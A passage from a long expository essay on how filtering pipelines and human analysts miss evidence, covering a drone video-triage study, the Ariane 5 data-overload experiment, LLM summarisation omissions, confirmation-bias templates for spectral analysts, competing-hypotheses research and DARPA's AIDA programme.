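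The event that stopped at 3.192 may therefore have fallen short for lack of time as much as lack of evidence. If its score was rising steadily over those 539 ticks, about 100 more ticks would have taken it over the boundary without any new information. A real target could also be missed because a single unfavourable answer, perhaps from a moment when a tree hid half the car, lowered its score at every tick until the gate stopped allowing new comparisons.

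The gate saves less computing than one might expect. The object detector took more than 91% of processing time on both flights that Venkat and Anjali profiled, and the semantic comparison took about 2% or less. They could have run the comparison twice as often with very little extra processing time.

More frequent comparisons would still not be fully independent. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, point out that when neither the robot nor the scene moves, the robot's detector gives nearly the same response to every image. They expected images beyond the first handful to add no new information. Their software learned how strongly nearby observations were correlated and sent the robot to viewpoints that would add more information.

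In *AeroBelief*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give each observation in a drone search an identity so the software doesn't count it twice. They also require similar frames to be either spaced apart or statistically corrected for their similarity. In 4,320 simulated searches, they tested a stricter stopping rule that required, among other things, two positive views of the most likely location. False confirmations fell from 30.42% to 0.67%. The rule needed more observations, and the simulation supplied the sensor's exact error rates, which an operator in the field would have to estimate.

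### The detection that disappeared

Correcting the tracker eliminated the one success on flight 0104, the silver sedan. A detector's boxes shift slightly from frame to frame, even around a parked car, and the first version of the tracker counted some of this jitter as movement. It measured one parked pickup at 6.21 pixels per second, above the limit of 3 for a stationary object, so the software never recorded the pickup as staying in place. Venkat and Anjali changed the rule so that movement counts only when opposite edges of the box move together. If the right edge jumps four pixels and the left edge stays still, the new rule records no movement.

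After the correction, the normality model accepted only 33 observations on flight 0104, down from 228. The other 195 had come from trembling boxes around parked vehicles. The model needed at least 120 observations, so the software could no longer report the sedan. The measurement error had probably caused the software both to miss the parked pickup, by making its location look normal, and to detect the sedan, by giving the model enough false data to start working.

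Venkat and Anjali scored all five of their flights with the corrected code on one computer:

| Flight | Observations (minimum 120) | Model ready | Events staged | Events reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 (control) | 225 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0102 | 232 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0104 | 30 | No | 4 | 0 |
| 0106 | 400 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0107 | 111 | No | 1 | 0 |

(The count of 33 for flight 0104 came from a second computer.) In total, the software reported one of the seven events and raised no false alarms. Five of the seven took place on flights where the model never became ready, so the software could not have reported them. On the other two staged flights, it reported one of the two events.

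Venkat and Anjali rightly decline to calculate a detection rate from this. Even if the seven events were independent, a 95% confidence interval for recall would run from below 1% to 58%, and they are not fully independent because four occurred on the same flight. All five flights took place on the same day. The people who staged the events also wrote the log used as ground truth, and nobody annotated the footage independently. The footage and result files are not public.

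A company funded the work, and the authors were also seeking a US government small-business research award. These interests are a weaker reason to doubt the failures than they would be to doubt a success, because a sponsor gains little from a result of one in seven. A discrepancy in another test is more worrying. When a laboratory at the University of Alabama in Huntsville ran the software on the flight 0104 clip to measure its power use, the semantic model ran 28 times instead of 12, and the software sent three reports instead of one. The records contain no explanation for the difference. On the laboratory's small computer, the software also processed at most 0.82 seconds of video per second, which is too slow for live use.

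An analyst at the other end of the link would receive a short finding without the video it was based on. The study also had no human reviewers, so it did not test whether anyone could judge such a finding correctly.

### Why the emptiest flight saved the most data

In the original run of flight 0104, the drone sent 38,736 bits, or about 184 a second, which Venkat and Anjali give as a 41,977-fold reduction. The largest reduction in the study, 155,830-fold, came from the control flight, where they staged nothing. The ratio is the size of the video divided by the size of the messages. Video of an uneventful car park is still large, but the drone sends little more than heartbeats, the regular signals that show the radio is working. The ratio depends heavily on how much happens in front of the camera. A drone with a broken detector would have achieved just as high a ratio on the control flight,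 and a higher one than the working drone on flight 0104.

The ratio also depends on what the drone's messages are compared with. In a partial trial of ordinary video compression, Venkat and Anjali set one modern encoder to produce 1,000 bits a second, and it produced 44 times that. Such a stream is only about 240 times larger than the drone's messages. The picture may have been too poor to use, and they excluded the trial from their results because they could not run the other encoders under the same settings.

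A reduction in processing means more if the same test also checks for missed targets. Li and colleagues ran their selection software on photographs from seven drone flights and compared it with a version that applied the same detector without selecting images. The selective version processed 422 images instead of 1,762 and still confirmed all eight targets. The comparison doesn't account for anything the detector itself missed, and the detector recognised the target in only 58 of 81 test views where the target was fully visible.

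### Testing the repairs

Venkat and Anjali conclude that each of their three misses needs a repair at a different stage. This is more useful to an engineer than an overall recall figure, which doesn't show where to begin. But the trace identifies only the first stage that stopped an event. If the pickup had passed the place test, the semantic comparison might still have rejected it.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to test repairs before building them. The researchers studied a program that captioned photographs in three stages. People corrected the output of one stage by hand, the program continued from the corrected version, and other people rated the final captions. Correcting the final ranking of captions improved the results by 27%, while correcting the object detector, which the designers had assumed mattered most, improved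 them by 18%. Some corrections made captions worse. In one case, people removed a wrong word from the detector's list, and the next stage, which rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, produced a caption about a person. The tracker correction on flight 0104 also made one stage more accurate and the final result worse.

An engineer could apply the method to the drone pipeline by drawing the missing track by hand, or raising the pickup's place score to 0.6, and then replaying the flight to see whether the pipeline produces a report. This works only for events somebody already knows about. Nobody has a list of staged events for an operational flight, so an investigator would need the original video, or at least a discard sample from it, to find an event that never produced a track.

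One proposed fix for absorption is a frozen reference. The software would learn what is normal on an earlier flight and then stop learning, so a waiting vehicle could not change what counts as normal. The model would also be ready at take-off, which would have removed one obstacle on flights 0104 and 0107. But *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Background Subtraction* (2017) notes that the footage used to build a background is seldom free of foreground objects. The software would treat a pickup that arrived before the reference flight as normal from the start. A background that adapts too slowly also goes out of date. If the software updates the background only with pixels it classifies as background, a background pixel wrongly classified as an object may never be added back.

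The drone would need a new reference for each site because its place scores do not transfer between sites. Several of its thresholds are also fixed in pixels for a single flying height. Venkat and Anjali leave open whether the model should carry over between flights.

A narrower fix would exclude a track's own observations when scoring its location. In the invented formula, a pickup that had supplied all 68 observations would then score 1 instead of 0.129. This works only if tracking is continuous. If the tracker loses the pickup and later treats it as a new vehicle, the old observations will count against it again. *Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image* (2025) offers an alternative for illegally parked cars. Once the software detects that a car has stopped, it monitors the car through a separate image comparison, which should keep working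 after the car has become part of the background image.

The easiest fix is to add one bit to each heartbeat that shows whether the software is ready to report. The heartbeat currently lets an operator tell a quiet scene from a dead radio, but on flights 0104 and 0107 the radio worked and the software was not ready. The drone recorded this in its own files but did not transmit it.

Software engineers already make this distinction. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers, checks separately whether a program is working and whether it is ready, and can stop sending requests to one that is not ready (Kubernetes documentation, *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*). The US standards institute, NIST (2021), includes a similar idea in its four principles for explainable AI. This is the "knowledge limits" principle, under which a system operates only in the conditions it was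 designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

An operator who knew the drone was not ready could keep it in the air longer or send someone to look. But a signal based only on the number of observations would have shown "ready" on flight 0106, where the model had 400 observations and the software still missed the only event. It would also have shown "ready" on the original run of flight 0104, when most of the observations came from parked vehicles.

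## Ten intelligence analysts and a database of 2,000 reports

The drone sent its operator short findings without the video behind them. In an earlier study, ten intelligence analysts filtered a database using keywords they chose themselves, and could open any document in it. The researchers analysed the work of eight of them, and all eight had missed some of the best documents without realising it.

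In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) asked the analysts to explain why a European rocket had failed and what the immediate effects were. The study belongs to the same research programme as the 2002 diagnosis of data overload. The database held about 2,000 news articles and other published texts, not sensor data, so a writer had interpreted the evidence before any analyst saw it. The analysts mostly compared writers' explanations and seldom reasoned from the original observations.

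The task imitated a common assignment. One analyst told the researchers that he once had 24 hours to report everything known about the command structure of a country that nobody was monitoring. His keyword search returned 42,000 documents, and he estimated he could scan 15,000 in a day.

### The rocket and the question

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket, Flight 501, veered off course and broke up less than a minute after lift-off, with four Cluster research satellites on board. Engineers had reused guidance software from the Ariane 4, a slower rocket. The Ariane 5 produced a horizontal velocity value too large for the software to store, and the main guidance unit and its backup both shut down. The flight computer then read their diagnostic messages as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles.

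The analysts had 7 to 30 years of experience, but none had followed this rocket programme closely. In sessions of three to four hours, they could search by keyword, browse the results by title and date, and copy passages into a text editor. They thought aloud as they worked and finished with a spoken briefing.

About 60% of the documents concerned the accident, and only about 5% were irrelevant, such as articles about women named Ariane. Relevant documents were therefore easy to find, but accurate and up-to-date ones were harder. The researchers had marked nine documents as the best.

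They left two analysts out of the results. One investigated the wrong satellite failure. The other would not finish without a printer, because he normally laid printed reports side by side and marked the discrepancies on them.

### From 725 hits to three documents

Participant 5 began by searching for the European Space Agency by name or initials, which returned 725 documents. He scanned three articles to learn the date of the accident, then limited the search to documents published after 1 June 1996. That left 419, and he did no more keyword searches. He opened 28 of them, of which 24 were relevant, and based his briefing mainly on three. The researchers identified these key documents from his behaviour, such as reading them for a long time and calling one "remarkably good".

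The published accounts differ on how good his selection was. According to the text of the 2001 paper, he opened six of the nine best documents, and all three of his key documents were among them. According to its tables, he opened two of the nine and relied on one. The table below uses the lower figure.

| Participant | Minutes | Documents in final query | Best nine: returned | Documents opened | Best nine: opened | Inaccurate statements |
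|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relied on at least one of the best nine** | | | | | | |
| 2 | 73 | 161 | 6 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 68 | 169 | 7 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 96 | 419 | 7 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 73 | 66 | 7 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| **Relied on none of them** | | | | | | |
| 3 | 24 | 22 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 32 | 184 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 27 | 194 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 44 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

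The keyword search was only the first stage of filtering. Eight analysts were each looking for the nine best documents, which gave 72 chances to find one. Their queries returned the document in 43 cases, a recall of 60%, but the analysts opened it in only 14 of those, which reduced overall recall to 19%. Browsing therefore lost a larger share of the documents than searching did. Participant 8's query returned eight of the nine, but he opened none of them.

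Titles and dates helped the analysts somewhat. If each had opened the same number of documents at random from the final query, they would have opened the best documents about five times in total instead of 14. But a title could easily mislead. "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings" was a one-paragraph abstract that contained very little information, while "Board Faults Ariane 5 Software", published four days later, was one of the nine best documents.

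Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, found that the analysts only narrowed their searches. Some said aloud that they should try a new search, or worried that they didn't know what else the database contained, but they stayed with the results they had. A new query erased their marks and their arrangement of the screen, which discouraged them from starting one.

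### Did more time prevent mistakes?

The four analysts who relied on at least one of the best documents spent 78 minutes on average and made no inaccurate statements in their spoken briefings. The other four averaged 32 minutes and 1.5 inaccurate statements. Both groups covered about half of the 20 topics the researchers checked, so the second group's additional errors did not come from saying more.

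Patterson and colleagues think persistence is the best explanation. The first group worked longer, opened about three times as many documents, and so had more chances to find good ones. The researchers considered nine other explanations, including better searching, more experience and more prior knowledge, and found little support for any of them.

Eight people are too few to rule those explanations out. On average, the first group's queries returned nearly seven of the nine best documents, and the second group's returned four. That looks like a substantial difference in searching, but the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.34 because a sample this small can reveal only very large differences.

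The analysts also chose how long to work. Those who worked longer may have been more careful people who would have made fewer mistakes in any amount of time. Or finding a good document may have lengthened the session by giving the analyst more to follow up. An experiment with randomly assigned deadlines could separate these possibilities.

The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. Only three analysts made any of the inaccurate statements in the count, and all three were in the second group. A random split of these eight analysts into two groups of four would put all three in the second group about 7% of the time (5 in 70). Patterson and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03, but they warn that they ran several tests on a small sample and that the results are only suggestive.

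The data also allow a competing explanation. The same three analysts had all used "1996", the year of the accident, as a search term, and none of the other five had. The term favoured articles from that year. Between 14% and 27% of the documents in their final queries dated from after 1996, compared with 33% to 44% for the four other analysts whose results the researchers dated. At least two of the six inaccurate statements repeated predictions that later proved wrong, so the search term may have contributed to those. It would not explain participant 3's mistaken assumption that insurance would cover the satellites.

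Participant 9's case is some direct evidence that further reading helps. He first reported that the rocket had a mechanical fault, relying on an article from the day after the accident, when nobody yet knew the cause. The researchers then asked him to show how he would become more confident in his answer. He read more articles, found that software was to blame, and corrected himself. But the researchers had both asked him to check his answer and given him time to do it, and either could have led him to correct it.

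### Two analysts and the same conflicting reports

Participants 6 and 7 read the same two conflicting reports about why the rocket had swivelled. In the first, a translated article from 5 July 1996, the writer claimed that the guidance units had reset themselves in mid-flight and taken the rocket's position at that moment as their new reference. The second, from 16 September, gave the correct explanation, which was that the units had sent diagnostic information that the computer mistook for flight data.

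Participant 6 read the July article first and adopted its explanation. He opened the September report last, when he was already thinking about why testing had not revealed the fault, and gave no sign of noticing that its explanation conflicted with the article's. Asked why he had stopped searching, he answered, "It doesn't look like anybody will have any different opinions." In this case both stages of the filter had let the right document through, but the analyst still missed what it contained.

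Participant 7 read the September report, then another from 29 July with the same explanation, and then the translated article, whose account was wrong. He noticed that the article contradicted the reports. He admitted that its account sounded good, but he preferred the 29 July report because it was later, came from a more authoritative publication, and was not a translation. His briefing still mentioned a diagnostic "reset" mode, which came from the account he had rejected.

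Patterson and colleagues observe that he overlooked the September report, which would have corroborated his choice. It might have added less than they suggest. The two reports have the same dates as two Aviation Week articles among the nine best documents, and their passages about diagnostic data are almost identical in wording. Both writers were probably summarising the official inquiry, an excellent source that had published its findings on 19 July, so the two reports would not be independent evidence.

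A claim seems better supported each time it reappears, even if every version comes from one source. Analysts call this "creeping validity". During his second attempt, participant 9 opened a November 1997 article for the third time. He first took it as confirmation of an earlier message, then wondered whether it was the same message.

Nearly every analyst forgot where a passage came from or lost count of how many independent reports supported a claim. They knew how to avoid these mistakes, for instance by printing the reports and highlighting each topic in its own colour. But this took a long time, and they said they also tended to skip it at work when they were busy.

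### Corrections that nobody opened

Checking one report against another did little to protect analysts from outdated information. Participant 6 briefed that the Cluster satellite programme was over. He had read an article from the day after the accident in which a scientist called the mission "dead, dead, dead", and another from a month later, by a different author, that seemed to agree. Both reflected what people believed at the time. Officials later considered rebuilding one satellite, and in April 1997 they announced that they would rebuild all four.

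Participant 7 made the same mistake in a written briefing, although he knew more about the accident beforehand than most of the others. The researchers counted inaccurate statements only in spoken briefings, so their count for his group is zero.

Three analysts reported how long the accident had delayed the next Ariane 5 launch. Before the accident, the launch was planned for about September 1996, and the rocket actually flew on 30 October 1997. Participant 6 repeated an early prediction of a six-month delay. Participant 4 did better by searching for both the planned and actual launch dates. He found the actual date, but he also found a March 1997 article that gave May 1997 as the initial date. May 1997 was already a revised date, so a delay of more than a year looked like five months. Participant 5 opened 11 documents and described a launch that was repeatedly postponed.

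Few of the analysts looked specifically for updates. A correction to a minor point might appear months later in an article about something else, with no hint of it in the title. Even an analyst who looked for a correction could stop at the wrong article, as Participant 4 did.

### Repairs proposed for the analysts' tools

In *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst*, Patterson, Woods and colleagues (2001) based animated mock-ups of new tools on these observations. The mock-ups illustrated ideas for discussion, and the researchers did not measure whether such tools would reduce mistakes.

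One tool would immediately show how each search term changed the results. An analyst who mistyped "Ariane" as "Aerian" would see that word reduce the count to zero. Adding "1996" to a query cut the share of documents from later years from 40% to 22%, and an analyst who saw this could decide whether to keep the term. The tool would also flag misused synonyms. Participant 6 had required documents to contain both a word for destruction or explosion and a form of "fail", which excluded any article that used only one of them.

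Reading a random sample of the discarded documents would have been a simpler check, but only a partial one. Participant 5's final query left out about 1,580 documents, at least half of them probably relevant or close to it. If he had read 20 of these, he would have seen at once that he was missing relevant material. But according to the tables, only two of the nine best documents were outside his query, so a sample of that size would have had less than a 3% chance of including either.

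Another mock-up suggests documents likely to be among the best. In one version, the software looks for untranslated articles of more than 1,000 words from trusted publications, and leaves out abstracts. The researchers expected such rules to make mistakes, so they wanted analysts to be able to see the rules and change them. The word limit would have rejected four of the nine best documents on the researchers' own list, which are shorter than that. An analyst who saw only the suggestions would have no reason to suspect that the limit existed, and so would not know to lower it.

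To track sources, the software would link every copied passage to its original document and flag passages that came from the same source. Analysts could also mark conflicts and unresolved questions. Patterson and colleagues thought analysts would reject a tool that required them to classify every relationship between documents, because the analysts they watched made only rough distinctions, such as "uncertain" or "verified".

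Updates were the hardest problem. The researchers suggested plotting the date of each report on one timeline and the event date it predicted on another, so that a slipping launch date would be easy to see. They thought software might also recommend articles that could contain corrections, but expected many of the recommendations to be wrong. Reminding analysts to search more widely might fail too, because those with short deadlines might not have time to do so.

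An experienced analyst who saw one of the mock-ups imagined selecting 100 documents out of 100,000 and asked "what is still in the other 99.9%?" He suggested running many ready-made topics against the whole database at once, to see whether anything important lay outside his own. But someone would have to keep the list of topics up to date, and a topic nobody had thought of would still be missing.

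### When a language model does the searching

Language models can now run searches and summarise the results for an analyst. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that they make some of the same mistakes, although the tasks involved business research, stories, meetings and academic papers, not intelligence work.

*AlphaEval* (2026) tested AI agents on workplace tasks, including a report on failures among start-ups that build AI agents. No model mentioned the distressed sale of Robin AI, a prominent example. The models had all searched for start-ups in general rather than for failures or bankruptcies, so announcements of successful funding dominated the results. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked about a company's latest funding round and gave figures for an earlier one, without warning that they might be out of date. This resembles participant 6's mistake about the satellites, although his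 sources carried dates he could check.

Better searching would not solve all of this. *MSRS* (2025) gave models the right documents, so any omission had to come from the summarising. Human judges found that meeting summaries by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 left out several minor details 60% of the time and several major ones 35% of the time. Their story summaries left out several minor details 40% of the time. These rates may have fallen since, as GPT-5, a newer model, received higher automatic quality scores on the same material.

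Readers may not notice such gaps. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged answers about scholarly papers. All ten pointed out incomplete answers before the researchers prompted them to look for particular errors. Some answers ignored an entire paper or left a gap in the chronology. According to the study, a subtle omission can do as much harm as a large one, because the answer still looks informative enough. These experts were evaluating the answers, but an analyst with a deadline may be using the summary to avoid reading the documents.

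Citations can help an analyst check a summary only if they are correct. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) compared two models on ten social-science searches. Raters commented on eight partly correct summaries by Llama 4 Scout and complained four times about wrong or invented study numbers. GPT-4o mini did not make that mistake, but it left out some search results and made unsupported guesses. An analyst could catch a wrong study number by looking it up, but would have to go back to the full list to find an omitted result.

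Researchers have paid less attention to that kind of checking than to the tools. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of work on intelligence from public sources, counts 14 studies of collection, 12 of analysis and only 4 of human review. It cites a test in which GPT-4 sorted cybersecurity posts from Twitter and scored 0.94 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. The survey describes this as good enough for large-scale sorting under human supervision. If precision and recall were both 94%, the model would still discard 6 of every 100 relevant posts before the supervisor saw them.

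## Spectral analysts asked to confirm a hypothesis

In the rocket study, one analyst adopted the first explanation he read and gave no sign of noticing when a later report contradicted it. This may have been confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a hypothesis already in mind and to give it too much weight. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2009), in *Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data*, tested for this bias among ten spectral analysts at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Each set of sensor results came with a suggested hypothesis. When the hypothesis was false, analysts who worked in their usual way accepted it in 7 of 15 judgments, compared with 2 of 15 for analysts who had to list other possible causes.

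### From a sensor reading to a chemical leak

The paper opens with an invented example. After a flood, hundreds of sites may be leaking chemicals into the water, and crews can contain only a few of the leaks. An aircraft flies over a chemical plant that may be leaking ethylene glycol, a poisonous liquid used in antifreeze. There is a small discoloured plume in the water. Software processes the spectral data, and an analyst compares the result with a laboratory measurement of how ethylene glycol absorbs light, called its signature. She finds a match and reports that she is 85% confident of a leak.

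Her figure looks like the output of a calculation, but it depends on three inferences, and each has a rival cause:

| Observation or finding | What the analyst infers from it | Rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor recorded the expected pattern | The water really absorbed light in that pattern | Sensor error |
| The water absorbed light in that pattern | The water contains ethylene glycol | Propylene glycol, a chemical with a similar signature |
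| The water contains ethylene glycol | The plant is leaking | Remnants of an earlier spill |

The analyst can't check whether the sensor was working. She doesn't know which other chemicals the plant handles, or whether her library of signatures includes them all.

Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose that a leak would always produce the reading. Without a leak, there is a 10% chance that glycol remains from an earlier spill. If none remains, there is a 20% chance that propylene glycol produces the same absorption, and failing that, a 5% chance that a sensor error produces the reading. The probability of getting the reading without a leak is then:

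1 − (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.316

The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.316, or about 3.2. If the odds of a leak were 1 to 10 before the flight, the reading raises the probability to 24%. An analyst who considered only sensor error would use a likelihood ratio of 20 and arrive at 67%. To justify 85% from the same starting odds, she would need a ratio of about 57, which would require the rival causes together to have less than a 2% chance of producing the reading.

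Lehner and colleagues designed a form, called a template, to make analysts think about these causes. The analyst writes the chain from hypothesis to evidence down one side and a rival cause for each step down the other, then rates how likely each rival is. A second template covers evidence against the hypothesis. For example, floodwater might have diluted the glycol until an airborne sensor could no longer detect it, so a negative reading would not clear the plant. The templates imitate a Bayesian network, a diagram that attaches probabilities to causes and effects, but require far fewer numerical judgments.

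### Six problems, three with a false hypothesis

The researchers grouped the ten analysts by experience and then randomly assigned five to use the templates and five to work without them. Each analyst worked alone on the same six problems. Software had already processed the data, and the analysts interpreted its results without running any further analysis. In one problem, they had to decide whether stained ground near a pipeline was a new oil spill. They received an image, spectra of the stain and its surroundings, and library spectra of vegetation, hydrocarbons and asphalt.

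That hypothesis was true, as were two others, one about stressed vegetation and one about a leak of the insecticide malathion. The three false hypotheses were that a petrochemical plant was polluting the coast with ethylene glycol, that oil had escaped the barrier around a storage tank, and that a scene contained the minerals jarosite and goethite.

The analysts had to call each hypothesis true or false and rate how strongly the evidence supported or opposed it. They thought aloud so the researchers could count the alternative causes each analyst considered.

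| | With templates | Without templates |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses accepted | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| False hypotheses accepted | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| False hypotheses rated as supported by the evidence | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Alternative causes per problem, true hypotheses | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Alternative causes per problem, false hypotheses | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Mean time per problem | 31 minutes | 19 minutes |

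The support ratings are the better measure, because analysts who thought the evidence was balanced still had to choose true or false. Analysts who used the templates did better on both measures. Greater scepticism alone doesn't explain this, because it would also have led them to reject more of the true hypotheses, and they accepted one more true hypothesis than the other group did.

The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that analysts are biased to begin with. On the false hypotheses, analysts without templates rated the evidence as supporting the hypothesis six times, opposing it six times and neutral three times. Analysts who were unsure, not biased, might have given the same ratings. The case for bias depends on a comparison with the true hypotheses, where the same analysts rated the evidence as supporting 12 times and opposing only once. But those were different problems, and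 the false ones may have been harder. The template group did about equally well on both, which is some evidence against this, though the templates might have helped most on the hardest problems. A cleaner test would have given two groups the same data with opposite hypotheses, such as "the stain is new" and "the stain is old".

### Five people in each group

Each group's 30 judgments came from only five people, so one unusually careful analyst could have affected six of them. Lehner and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics and still found a significant difference between the groups on the false hypotheses (p = 0.017). However, they used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. They had predicted the direction, but they also acknowledged an argument that the templates might make bias worse by focusing analysts on one hypothesis.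 A two-tailed test, which allows for that result, would give a p-value of about 0.034 for the difference between the groups, still below the usual limit of 0.05. The p-value for bias in the group without templates would rise from 0.035 to about 0.07, above the limit.

Much of the difference came from the storage-tank problem, where four of the five template users correctly rated the evidence as opposing the hypothesis and nobody in the other group did. On the remaining false hypotheses, template users read the evidence correctly in 9 of 10 judgments, compared with 6 of 10 for the other group.

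The template group also spent 12 minutes longer on each problem. The study had no third group that spent the extra time without a template, so any task that kept analysts looking at the data might have helped. The researchers credit the reasoning that the templates encouraged, partly because people benefited even though they filled in the templates badly. About 15% of the entries for alternative causes made no logical sense, and about 16% of the sensible ones were in the wrong box. If the layout matters so little, a simpler prompt might work as well. The researchers hoped to find one and called for others to repeat the experiment.

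The templates take extra time, which limits where a pipeline could use them. In the earlier million-item example, spending 12 more minutes on each of the 10,089 items the filter passed to the reviewer would add about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one analyst. Spending it only on the 181 items the reviewer accepted would add 36 hours. That would also focus the effort on false acceptances, the kind of error the templates reduced.

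A colleague of the researchers suggested that accepting a doubtful hypothesis might have been prudent, because a missed chemical spill could harm people, while a false alarm would waste a crew's time. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a crew should go whenever the probability of a leak is above 10%. But the analysts were rating the evidence, and a good reason to send a crew doesn't justify reporting that the evidence supports a leak. In the flood example, whoever dispatches the few available crews has to know where the evidence is strongest. Lehner and colleagues replied that caution would not explain all six problems or the template group's better results. They left open whether analysts would lean the other way if false alarms were the worse mistake.

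### One label or a ranked list

A filter that labels a patch of water "ethylene glycol" gives the analyst a single hypothesis, as the MITRE experiment did. The analysts in that experiment had not chosen their hypotheses and had no stake in them, yet those without templates accepted nearly half of the false ones. If being asked about a hypothesis can lead analysts to accept a false one, a label could too. Sending the spectra along with the label may not prevent this, since the analysts in the experiment also had spectra.

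The experiment did not test this directly. The researchers supplied the hypotheses, and people may respond differently to a machine's answer. No group received a ranked list of possible materials, and every group received a suggested hypothesis with the data. The results therefore give no estimate of how many errors a filter would prevent by sending its top three choices instead of only the first.

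A ranked list would also leave out some possible explanations. Spectral matching software ranks materials, so its list could include propylene glycol but not an earlier spill or a faulty sensor. An analyst would have to think of those from knowledge of the plant and the instrument, and might be less likely to do so if they took the list to be complete.

### Comparing competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies already teach Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method for considering alternatives. Richards Heuer described it in a book the CIA published in 1999. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well cannot help choose between them, so the analyst sets it aside. The analyst prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, however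 much evidence supports the others. The analyst then checks how far the conclusion depends on particular assumptions and lists future observations that could change it.

An analyst using ACH would compare "leak" with "no leak", whereas one using the MITRE template starts with "leak" and looks for other explanations for each step. Lehner and colleagues thought the template suited sensor work better because many local factors, such as atmospheric effects or other chemicals, can make a reading misleading. They had also heard of analysts who used ACH for show, listing alternatives only to reject them.

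The early tests of ACH were small. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reviews several, including an experiment by Lehner's group with 24 people. There, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience as analysts, partly because experienced analysts showed less bias to begin with. Other studies lacked a suitable comparison group, and none measured whether people applied the method correctly.

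Dhami and her co-authors then ran a larger test with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. Half the analysts used ACH after half a day of training, and the rest worked however they liked. Both groups had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and figures for how common each fact was in each tribe. The most probable answer was the Conda tribe, at 46%. Of the ACH users, 9 of 25 (36%) chose it, compared with 8 of 24 (33%) in the other group and the 25% expected from guessing.

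The task was hard for ACH because the answer depended on base rates, in this case each tribe's share of the population. Conda made up 30% of the population and Acanda, another tribe, only 5%. The 12 facts raised Conda's probability from 30% to 46%, a factor of about 1.5, and Acanda's from 5% to 8%, a factor of 1.6. The facts therefore favoured the two tribes about equally, and Conda was the better answer only because of its larger share of the population. ACH has no step for such shares, and only 3 of its 25 users took them into account. In the other group 13 of 25 did, though they were no more accurate overall.

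Few of the trained analysts followed the method closely. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH requires, while 19 combined the evidence for and against. Nine reached final conclusions that did not match their own tables. The experiment therefore tested ACH as one organisation taught it and its analysts used it, and the method may perform differently when people follow every step. But agencies need a method that their analysts will follow. Dhami and colleagues point out that even a UK Ministry of Defence manual departs from Heuer's rule by telling analysts to add up how well the evidence fits each hypothesis.

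*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that ACH users judged the usefulness of information better, but that the control group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and coherent. These results come from the same experiment, so they do not independently confirm that ACH fails to improve accuracy. The facts about the captive were also guaranteed to be true. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) notes that earlier evaluations of ACH had assumed perfectly accurate evidence, an assumption a sensor analyst cannot make.

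The UK experiment has a more important limitation for cases where a filter sends analysts only one label. It gave participants all four hypotheses, and everyone in the control group considered all of them, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of an alternative they haven't been given. The MITRE templates did prompt analysts to think of more alternatives. But neither experiment compared the two methods, so it is unclear which would work better on the same data.

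### AIDA and alternatives produced by software

Both methods leave the analyst to find the alternatives. In 2017 DARPA started a programme, Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA), to build software that would find and keep them. DARPA (2017) was concerned that interpretations get dropped for lack of supporting evidence even when nothing contradicts them, and that combining separate analyses late in the process can then produce a false consensus.

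Suppose three explanations start out equally likely. An analysis of text gives them probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and an independent analysis of images gives 5%, 45% and 50%. If each report includes only the most likely explanation, the two reports conflict and neither mentions the second explanation. If both include all three probabilities, multiplying and rescaling them gives the second explanation a probability of 80%. Reporting only the most likely explanation can also create a false consensus. If three independent analyses each give 40%, 35% and 25%, all three reports will name the first explanation, although the combined probabilities make it only 52% likely.

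The AIDA systems worked in three stages. The first extracted people, events and relationships from each document, the second linked them across documents, and the third produced hypotheses or claims. NIST evaluated the systems in 2019, 2020 and 2022. *TAC Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA Phase 3 Evaluation Plan V1.4* describes the last round, which used English, Spanish and Russian material about COVID-19. In one test, a system received about 2,000 documents and three topics, and had to list the claims made about each topic with the most dissimilar ones first. In another, it received a claim and had to find other claims on the same topic and mark each as supporting, refuting or related to it.

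The scoring rewarded variety by giving a claim points only for correct information missing from the claims above it. Points counted for less further down the list. Before that discount, a claim with every field correct was worth up to 119.5 points. After a claim that cats can catch COVID-19, a claim that dogs can, or that cats cannot, could earn the full amount. The same claim about cats from a new source could earn at most 23.5 points, and an exact repeat earned nothing.

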